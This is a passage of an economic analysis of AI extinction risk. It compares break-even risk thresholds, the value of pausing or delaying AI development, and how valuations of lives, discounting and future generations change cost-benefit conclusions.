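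The break-even risk is about 9% if the future with AI is 10% better than the one without it, and 50% if it is twice as good. The difficult part is deciding how much better a much richer future would be.

### How quickly extra consumption loses value

An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is rich. Economists measure how fast its value falls with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. People with a high γ are cautious because winning a bet would add little to their well-being and losing it would take away a lot.

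If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

The working-paper version, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), calculates that ceiling from the value of a statistical life. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, the well-being from a year at consumption c is then 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore add only one unit a year, compared with the six that extinction would remove.

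Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it. He discounts future well-being at 2% a year, of which 1% is the death rate and 1% is impatience minus the birth rate. When consumption grows at rate g, total well-being is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g). The break-even risk for a γ of 2 then takes three steps:

1. Without AI, total well-being is 350 − 1/0.04 = 325.
2. With AI, it is 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.
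3. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Jones repeats this for other values of γ, for an AI that makes consumption infinite at once, and for one that also halves the death rate:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1%. The limit would be 14% if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level forever, but it is lower because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually make people rich without advanced AI.

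### Where the 33% comes from

In a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones summarised his results as a 33% risk with logarithmic utility, "2% or less" with a γ of 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves death rates. The 2% fits only a γ of 3, since his paper gives 4% to 5% for a γ of 2. The 33% comes from a simpler model, in which society chooses how many years to run an AI that adds 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. Another year is worthwhile as long as

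value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth ÷ risk

Here the right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. With logarithmic utility, it reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk is 33%. With a γ of 2, it reaches 10 after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%, and with a γ of 3, after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

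Under the same rule, AI is not worth starting if its risk exceeds the break-even level, which at today's ratio of 6 is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. This threshold doesn't depend on γ, which affects only how long to keep running AI. Consistent with this, Jones finds that at a risk of 2% a year, the best running time is zero for all three values of γ.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving death rates raises the break-even risk to more than 25%, even for very cautious people. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and in Jones's model it makes no difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills them. If AI changed only the death rate, the break-even risk would be

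1 − (m₁ + ρ) ÷ (m₀ + ρ)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with AI, and ρ is the rest of the discount rate. Jones lowers the death rate from 1% to 0.5% and sets ρ at 1%, which gives 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Faster growth adds little to this. With a γ of 2, the break-even risk is about 26% if AI halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%, compared with 29% if growth also rises to 10%.

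The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medical benefits, unless utility is close to logarithmic. If narrower AI tools could deliver most of the same cures, the break-even risk would be much closer to 5% or 2%. Jones also notes that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. His model treats them as equal, and giving extinction more weight would lower every figure in the table.

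### Growiec and Prettner's lower thresholds

Growiec and Prettner find far lower break-even risks. Their baseline has a γ of 1.5, a 3% discount rate, and growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and 30% with one. They conclude that society should build such an AI only under strict conditions:

- If AI might kill everyone at the moment it takes over, the chance must be below 0.28%. (One sentence in their paper has 0.0028%, but their table and summary both give 0.28%.)
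- If extinction is certain to follow eventually, it must come at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, and AI might also destroy humanity 50 years later because nobody can correct its goals, the chance of the later disaster must be below 1.2%.
- If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never build it.

These results are surprising, because a γ below 2 and growth of 30% should both make AI more attractive than in Jones's example. The gap arises mainly because Growiec and Prettner value life much more highly. Jones chooses his formula so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner use a formula in which life has no value at a consumption of 1, which they interpret as the minimum for survival. Their table implies that they set today's consumption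 at about 47,000, apparently in dollars a year. A person could then survive on $1 a year, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million.

Using Jones's value of life and keeping the paper's other assumptions raises the break-even risk from 0.28% to about 16% and reduces the 196 years to about 63. Keeping the paper's formula but setting the minimum for survival at $1,000 a year gives a break-even risk of about 9%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that society should refuse a risk of, say, 1%.

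Their tables also exaggerate the effect of risk aversion, because changing γ in their formula also changes the value of life. Moving from logarithmic utility (γ = 1) to a γ of 2 raises the value of a year of life from about 11 years of consumption to about 47,000, and lowers the break-even risk from 45% to one in 87,000.

The choice of threshold matters because forecasts of extinction fall in the same range as the thresholds. The superforecasters' 0.38% forecast from the 2022 tournament is above Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% but below all of Jones's figures. The experts' 3% is below Jones's break-even risk for a γ of 2 but above his break-even risk for a γ of 3. Both forecasts are far below his thresholds for an AI that halves death rates.

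### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could improve medicine enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the break-even risk is 33%.

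Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% and Jones's of 25% come from the same formula with different inputs. Bostrom assumes that the yearly death rate falls from 2.5% to 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and doesn't discount the future. With a discount rate of 3%, his break-even risk falls to 44%, because most of those years are far away. If the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it, adding that discount rate changes the recommendation in Bostrom's tables from launching as soon as possible to never launching.

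People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he adds this preference to the model, the best launch date generally moves later.

### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the risk over time, society can also launch later. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people who might have lived for centuries die during the wait. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would cost as much life as it saves, which happens when the risk has fallen to

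(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

where k is the rate at which the risk declines. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this target is about 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is eight months, and starting from 50%, it is 9.4 years. A starting risk of 5% is already below the target, so the model recommends launching at once.

Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch because waiting then achieves little, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

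The model overstates the harm of short delays, though. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, a rate chosen to give an average of 40 remaining years of life. But Bostrom also mentions that 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion. Most people now alive will die decades from now. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% lowers the target risk from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait would then be several years instead of eight months, even allowing for a rising death rate as people age.

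*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) looks instead at humanity's survival. The downside of waiting is then the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war, causes extinction first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of research raises the chance of surviving AI by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year, even slow safety progress justifies a long wait. Binder adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk, and warns that better safety techniques might therefore encourage some of them to launch sooner.

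### Pauses in Jones's model

In the forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model, along with 2% annual growth whenever the AI is not running. Adding this growth alone makes AI less attractive and, in one nearly logarithmic case, shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then tests a six-month pause before society starts using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He assumes the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves expected welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

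In Jones's simple model, more cautious people gain less from a pause because they would run this AI for less time. A society with a γ of 2 would run it for only about five years, at a total risk of about 5%, so cutting the yearly risk by a tenth would remove only half a percentage point. With logarithmic utility, the society would run it for about 80 years, and the same cut would remove much more risk.

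Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the yearly risk declines by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original table, pausing was worthwhile only when γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he added a correction saying that his code had found local optima instead of the best overall choice, and that he had found worthwhile pauses with new code. The original table is therefore not good evidence that cautious societies should avoid pausing. The correction doesn't apply to the six-month results.

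### The risk reduction a pause must buy

A pause can also be judged without finding its ideal length. Suppose that a successful AI would give everyone alive at the time a very long life, and that P is the risk of extinction without a pause. If a share d of the population dies during the pause, then

break-even reduction = (1 − P) × d ÷ (1 − d)

The factor 1 − P appears because the people who die during the pause lose a long life only if the AI would have turned out well. With 170,000 deaths a day and eight billion people, the required reductions in percentage points are:

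| Length of delay | Risk of 1% without the delay | Risk of 10% | Risk of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One year | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Twelve years | Cannot break even | 9.2 | 2.6 |

To break even, a one-year pause has to remove more than 75% of a 1% risk but only 7% of a 10% risk, so people who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree even more about the value of a pause.

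A pause can break even with a smaller reduction in risk if AI would do less for health. In Jones's model with a γ of 2 and a starting risk of 1%, a one-year pause must lower the risk by 0.64 percentage points if AI would halve death rates, but by only 0.18 points if it would bring growth alone.

Lost income matters much less than lost medical progress. At $10 million per life, a pause that cost the United States $1 trillion would break even if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by 0.03 percentage points. A pause that stopped medical AI as well as the most dangerous research would therefore be much harder to justify than one that let medical work continue.

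### Whether delay makes AI safer

A pause reduces risk only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models two kinds of danger. The first comes from operating a powerful model and accumulates every month. The second comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. If a company stops all research and uses its computers only to serve customers, the first danger keeps accumulating and the next advance remains just as dangerous. Such a pause has drawbacks but no safety benefit, so it can't break even.

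Under Gan's main policy, a company first puts all of its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so after a year the company can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety research.

In his scenario, full-speed development again takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control. A version of the policy that delays development by up to a year lowers the risk to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If loss of control is as bad as extinction, a one-year delay must lower a 75% risk by 0.20 percentage points to break even. The policy lowers it by 67 points, more than 300 times as much.

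The evidence for that fall is much weaker than the margin suggests. Gan took both the 75% and the productivity of safety research from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. He writes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. In the scenario, halving the danger takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety. The final model needs about 5.8 halvings to keep the risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of roughly 1% a month. If research were half as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet that ceiling and still finish within a year of the original schedule.

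Regulators could instead set a safety floor, a minimum share of computing power that companies must devote to safety research. If companies took this computing power from serving customers rather than from capability research, the floor would not delay AI. Nobody would wait longer for new medicines, so the policy would break even with a much smaller reduction in risk. But the floor would fix only the amount of safety research, and the remaining danger would depend on how productive that research was. A ceiling on risk limits the danger but leaves the length of the delay uncertain.

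### Anthropic's six weeks

A company can delay its own work by much longer than it delays AI as a whole. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

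*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". Other companies keep developing AI during the postponement, so it may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. If it delays them and the medical benefits by only two or three days, it would do far less harm than a six-week pause. At a 10% risk of extinction, it would then break even by lowering that risk by about one in 20,000.

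Two or three extra days alone are unlikely to achieve even that, but better protection of the model or a better training method might. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. That could matter more than when training starts.

### Long delays and rivals

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, postponing superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, this is a twelve-year delay. At a starting risk of 75%, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk to 72.4%. At a starting risk of 10%, it has to remove nearly all of the risk to break even, and at 1%, even removing all of it would not be enough.

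Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. On his view, a short delay with much better safety work could achieve more than a long one without it. But if Lifland is right, even good work during a short delay would leave a serious risk, although the delay could still easily pass the break-even test.

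Amodei considers a pause in developing advanced AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland wants to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as needed to keep the lead.

The calculation can also include the risk that a rival takes the lead during a pause. Suppose a one-year pause lowers a 10% risk of catastrophe to 5% if the leading country keeps its lead, but raises it to 25% if a less careful rival overtakes it. If the rival has a 10% chance of taking the lead, the average risk is 7%, a reduction of three percentage points, and the pause easily breaks even. If the chance is 30%, the average risk is 11%, higher than without the pause. The pause breaks even only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 21%.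 An international agreement that made losing the lead less likely could turn a harmful pause into a worthwhile one, even if safety research was no more productive.

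## How the valuation of harm changes the answer

Doubling the value of a loss halves the break-even reduction. Analysts can disagree about the loss from human extinction by a factor of billions, because they have to decide whose lives count and how far into the future.

Suppose a policy costs the US government $10 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of extinction. In the table, only the valuation of harm changes. The calculations are this report's own and assume 340 million Americans and a world population of eight billion.

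| How the loss is valued | Loss | Break-even reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, $12 million per life, 30 years from now, discounted at 7% | $540 trillion | 1 in 54,000 |
| Posner's value for extinction | $600 trillion | 1 in 60,000 |
| Americans, $100,000 per year of life | $1.5 quadrillion | 1 in 150,000 |
| Americans, $12 million per life, 30 years from now, discounted at 2% | $2.3 quadrillion | 1 in 230,000 |
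| Americans, $7 million per life | $2.4 quadrillion | 1 in 240,000 |
| Americans, $12 million per life | $4.1 quadrillion | 1 in 400,000 |
| Americans, $14.2 million per life | $4.8 quadrillion | 1 in 480,000 |
| Everyone alive, $12 million adjusted for national income | $16 quadrillion | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Everyone alive, $12 million per life | $96 quadrillion | 1 in 10 million |
| The same, plus one future generation of equal size | $192 quadrillion | 1 in 19 million |
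| 10¹⁷ future people, $12 million per life, no discounting | $1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 120 trillion |

### The value of each life

The choice of VSL matters least. Raising it from the $7 million that Shulman and Thornley use as a low value to the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million only halves the required reduction. Shulman and Thornley argue that the standard figure may be too low for catastrophes. The EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths because dying of cancer is more unpleasant, and the same could be true of dying in a nuclear winter. Even a 50% premium would only lower the required reduction in the $12 million row from 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 600,000.

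Analysts can also count years of life instead of lives. If the average victim has 40 years left, a VSL of $12 million is equivalent to $300,000 per year of life. Counting years makes a big difference when a rule mainly protects the old or the young, but extinction would kill people of every age. The required reduction is larger in the table's life-year row because that row uses a value of $100,000 per year, which Shulman and Thornley get by updating a common US threshold for funding medical treatment.

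Counting life-years also shows how low Posner's value is. *The Black Hole Case* cites an estimate of $129,000 for one additional year of life. At that rate, one more year for the six billion people alive when Posner was writing was worth $774 trillion, so his $600 trillion equals the value of just over nine months of life for each of them.

### Americans or everyone

Valuing everyone alive equally makes the loss about 24 times as large as counting only Americans. In its 2023 circular, OMB told agencies to focus on US citizens and residents in many circumstances, but allowed them to include people abroad in the main analysis in some cases, such as when doing so might persuade other countries to act too.

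Viscusi (2024), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4*, disagrees about the order. Because statutes often refer to the good of the "Nation", he thinks agencies should always put US benefits first and, when appropriate, report global benefits alongside them. He would still count some effects abroad as US benefits, including other countries' reciprocal efforts and whatever Americans are willing to pay to protect foreigners.

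An agency that counts foreign lives must also decide how to value them. According to Viscusi, the EPA valued American deaths from climate change at the US VSL and deaths elsewhere at income-adjusted VSLs. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, and average world income is about a sixth of American income, the average life worldwide is valued at about $2 million. That lowers the global loss from $96 quadrillion to $16 quadrillion.

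This adjustment for income is hard to reconcile with agencies' use of one VSL for all Americans, rich and poor. Viscusi and a colleague estimate that the average VSL is 1.9 times the value that would apply to a worker at the tenth percentile of income. An official could defend the adjustment by saying that foreigners' own willingness to pay is the right measure of their benefit. But if Americans are paying for the policy, a domestic analysis should depend on how much Americans care about foreign lives, and nothing suggests that they care in proportion to foreign incomes.

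Sharing the cost has a similar effect to widening the scope. If the United States paid only a quarter of the $10 billion, roughly its share of world income, the policy would break even for Americans alone at 1 in 1.6 million, the same threshold as in the income-adjusted global row. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their conservative assumptions, it would cost too much for the United States alone, but a group of countries could find it worth funding together.

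### Discounting

If the spending and the protection come in the same year, the discount rate makes no difference. It matters when the money goes to something like research that protects people decades later. The 2003 circular, now back in force, uses rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2% for the first 30 years. For American lives at $12 million each, the break-even reductions are:

| When the protection comes | 7% | 3% | 2% |
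|---|---|---|---|
| The same year | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 30 years later | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 100 years later | 1 in 470 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 56,000 |

The VSL tends to rise with real incomes, which would offset part of the discounting but leave the difference between the rates. Over a century, the policy has to achieve about 120 times as much at a 7% discount rate as at 2%.

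OMB based its 2% discount rate on the average return, after inflation, on long-term US government debt over 30 years. Viscusi accepted that rate but wanted agencies to report results at 3% as well, partly because the Federal Reserve may have kept interest rates unusually low.

OMB's 2023 discount rates declined for effects more than 30 years away because the right future rate is uncertain. Suppose the rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar of benefit in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%, for an average of 18.5 cents. A single rate of 1.7% gives the same value. Discounting at 4%, the average of the two rates, would give only two cents. Using a geometric mean to combine rival models of a catastrophe causes a similar error.

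### Future generations

OMB acknowledged in 2023 that future people cannot take part in decisions that affect them, and that some consider it unethical to discount their well-being at all. It also said that an analysis of a rule against a catastrophe might include long-run effects on future generations.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a baseline discount rate of zero. It argues that ordinary rates of 3% to 8% are far higher than the yearly risk of extinction, and so make humanity's long-term survival look unimportant. The study also tests positive rates and negative ones, which give future people more weight than those alive now.

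The discount rate matters more than the decision to include future people. If eight billion people are alive at any time for as long as humanity lasts, and each year of life is valued at $129,000, the whole future is worth $15 quadrillion at a 7% discount rate, $34 quadrillion at 3% and $52 quadrillion at 2%. Without discounting, two million years (roughly the timescale of the Taiwanese study) are worth $2 × 10²¹, 40,000 times the value at 2%. At 3%, the next hundred years make up 95% of the total, even when an analyst includes every future generation.

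The last row of the first table uses Kent's estimate of 10¹⁷ future people. He assumes a population of about ten billion, with one in a hundred replaced each year for a billion years. Kent himself would count these lives, because he sees no good reason to value a stranger alive today over one born later. But he also asks who is harmed if future people never exist, and he thinks policy should follow the majority's view, which may differ from his.

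Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not base their policy on the value of future generations' existence. Doing so would justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting Social Security to fund permanently isolated underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much. Governments could still build refuges to the extent that people alive today are willing to pay for them.

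They also warn advocates against counting future generations in a policy's benefits and then applying a cost-effectiveness threshold from standard cost-benefit analysis. With a threshold of 1 in 120 trillion, almost any measure with the slightest effect on extinction risk would pass, so the test would no longer help a government choose between measures.

### Why the VSL may not apply

OMB restricts the VSL to small changes in risk. That doesn't necessarily rule out using it for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the restriction concerns how much the policy changes each person's chance of dying. At the threshold of 1 in 400,000, each American pays about $29 a year for a small reduction in risk, as they might for a smoke alarm.

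The VSL fails when a policy removes a large risk. Multiplying $12 million by a 10% risk gives $1.2 million per person, which most people don't have. In the table, all Americans' lives are worth $4.1 quadrillion, or about 130 years of US GDP, so the country could never pay that much for its survival.

Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by measuring the price as a share of consumption, which cannot exceed 100%. With logarithmic utility, their assumptions make a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. Multiplying this by a 10% risk of extinction gives an impossible 110% of consumption. But each dollar given up hurts more than the last, and accounting for this lowers the price to about 67% if consumption never grows. They don't calculate a price for more risk-averse people, because those people would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly everything to make it safe.

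The VSL may also be unreliable for very small changes in risk. At the break-even point of 1 in 10 million for everyone alive, the change is about a thousand times smaller than the 1 in 10,000 that VSL studies often use, and each person's protection is worth about $1.20. OMB warned that people often misjudge small changes in the probability of rare disasters, and that it is hard to find out what they would pay to avoid harms that are unprecedented or mainly affect others.

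All these figures are based on what people would pay for safety. An analyst could instead use the compensation they would demand to accept a risk, a measure OMB also recognises. The two amounts are close for small risks. For certain death, the most someone can pay to avoid it is everything they own, but there may be no sum for which they would accept it. Willingness to pay seems reasonable for asteroids, since nobody is responsible for them. If a laboratory or company creates the danger, people could argue that they have a right not to be exposed and that compensation is the proper measure. Using compensation would raise the value of the loss, possibly without limit.

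### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that the expected loss can be unbounded even if every possible loss is finite. This result, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger.

Suppose that a $1 trillion loss has a yearly chance of one in 1,000. If each loss ten times as large is only a twentieth as likely, the expected losses are $1 billion, $0.5 billion, $0.25 billion and so on, and they never add up to more than $2 billion. If each loss ten times as large is a fifth as likely, the expected losses are $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and so on, and the total grows for as long as larger losses are possible. Statisticians call this second pattern a fat tail. For the policy costing $10 billion a year, the results are:

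| Largest possible loss | Expected loss, thin tail | Expected loss, fat tail | Share to remove with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 quadrillion | $1.9 billion | $15 billion | 67% |
| $100 quadrillion | $2.0 billion | $63 billion | 16% |
| No limit | $2 billion | Unlimited | Any share above zero |

If the loss distribution has a thin tail, the policy costs more than the entire expected loss, no matter how large the largest possible loss is. If the tail is fat and losses have no upper limit, the policy breaks even however little of the risk it removes. The break-even probability of the catastrophe then falls to zero, and the calculation can justify spending any amount.

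In Weitzman's model, the fat tail arises because limited climate data cannot rule out extreme warming, so the probability falls only slowly as warming gets more severe. Each extra unit of consumption is also worth more as people get poorer, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Discounting an unlimited loss by any fixed factor leaves it unlimited. Weitzman caps the loss using a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life (VSL), but the expected loss grows without bound as that parameter rises. The value placed on extinction, which analysts know least about, therefore determines the answer.

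### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale climate economist, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. The distribution's tail has to be fat enough, and people have to be so averse to extreme losses that they would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a minute chance of the end of civilisation.

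In *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, Bailey reports the example Nordhaus used to show that people don't behave as the theorem implies. According to the theorem, the world would spend $10 trillion to prevent a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid impact, but it was actually spending perhaps $4 million a year on the danger from asteroids.

The example is good evidence that people don't treat extinction as infinitely bad. It is weaker evidence of how bad they think it is, for the same reasons that Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis gives only a clue to the probability.

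Paying $10 trillion to remove a one in 100 billion risk implies a loss of $10²⁴. The last row of the first table gives almost the same figure without relying on fat tails. Anyone who counts Kent's 10¹⁷ future people at $12 million each, without discounting, should be willing to pay $12 trillion to remove Nordhaus's asteroid risk. People who find that absurd have to discount the future, assign future lives a lower value, or limit what the present generation should pay.

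Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed" to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the specific form he gave them. Nordhaus's objection does not refute those ideas. In the example above, raising the limit from $1 quadrillion to $100 quadrillion quadruples the expected loss from a fat tail but hardly changes it for a thin one. An analyst who suspects a fat tail should therefore publish the threshold for several limits.

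### Several catastrophes at once

A break-even calculation normally evaluates one policy and holds everything else fixed. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can give the wrong answer when a society faces several major catastrophes. Adopting every policy can be a mistake even if each is worth its cost on its own.

Suppose that two catastrophes would each cause a large fall in consumption, and that the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, is 2. People would give up 20% of consumption for ever to prevent the first and 11% to prevent the second, if each were the only one on offer. Preventing either costs 10%. Both policies therefore pass. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the effects on welfare, expressed as an equivalent change in consumption, are:

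| Catastrophes prevented | Equivalent gain in consumption |
|---|---|
| First only | 12.5% |
| Second only | 1.1% |
| Both | 11.3% |

Preventing both is better than preventing neither but worse than preventing only the first. Once the first danger is gone, people expect to be better off, and protecting a dollar of future consumption is worth less to them. They would then pay only 9.0% to prevent the second catastrophe, which is less than the 10% it costs. In general, if w is the share people would pay to prevent a catastrophe on its own and t is the share it costs, the second is still worth preventing after the first if

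B₂ > K₂ × (1 + B₁)

where, for a γ of 2, B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − t) − 1. Here people would have to be willing to pay at least 12.2% to prevent the second catastrophe on its own, instead of the 10% that a separate test requires.

This effect also applies to small policies. If a society has already prevented the first catastrophe, a cheap measure against the second needs about 25% more benefit to break even. In 2023, OMB made the related point that a policy is worth more if it helps most when other things go badly, and suggested pandemic preparedness as a possible example.

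Risks of extinction can interact in the opposite way, because removing one danger is worth more when people are less likely to die from another. Suppose two dangers each have a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, and people discount the future at 2% a year. The expected discounted length of life is 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 25 years. Removing one danger raises it to about 33 years, and removing both raises it to 50. Removing the second danger adds twice as much as removing the first, so a government that tests each policy separately could reject two that would be worthwhile together.

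### When the valuation decides

Whether these choices affect the decision depends on how much risk the policy removes. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI by 2100 is about 0.005% a year, and the experts' 3% is about 0.04%. For the policy costing $10 billion a year, the share of that risk it must remove is:

| Value of the loss | Superforecasters' estimate | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
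| $600 trillion | 34% | 4% |
| Americans at $12 million | 5% | 0.6% |
| Everyone alive at $12 million | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The policy passes in all six cases if it removes half of the risk, and fails in all six if it removes only 0.01%. If it removes 10%, it passes under the experts' estimate with any of the three valuations, but under the superforecasters' estimate only if the harm is valued at more than $600 trillion. If it removes 1%, it passes under the superforecasters' estimate only if foreign lives are counted.

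How much the valuation matters depends on the policy's cost. On the superforecasters' estimate, spending 1% of US GDP cannot break even if only American lives count, but it breaks even by removing about 7% of the risk if each person alive worldwide is valued at $12 million. The decision then depends on whether the government values lives abroad. A reporting rule that costs $20 million a year breaks even under all three valuations and both forecasts if it removes 0.1% of the risk, so people who agree that it removes that much don't have to agree on the valuation.
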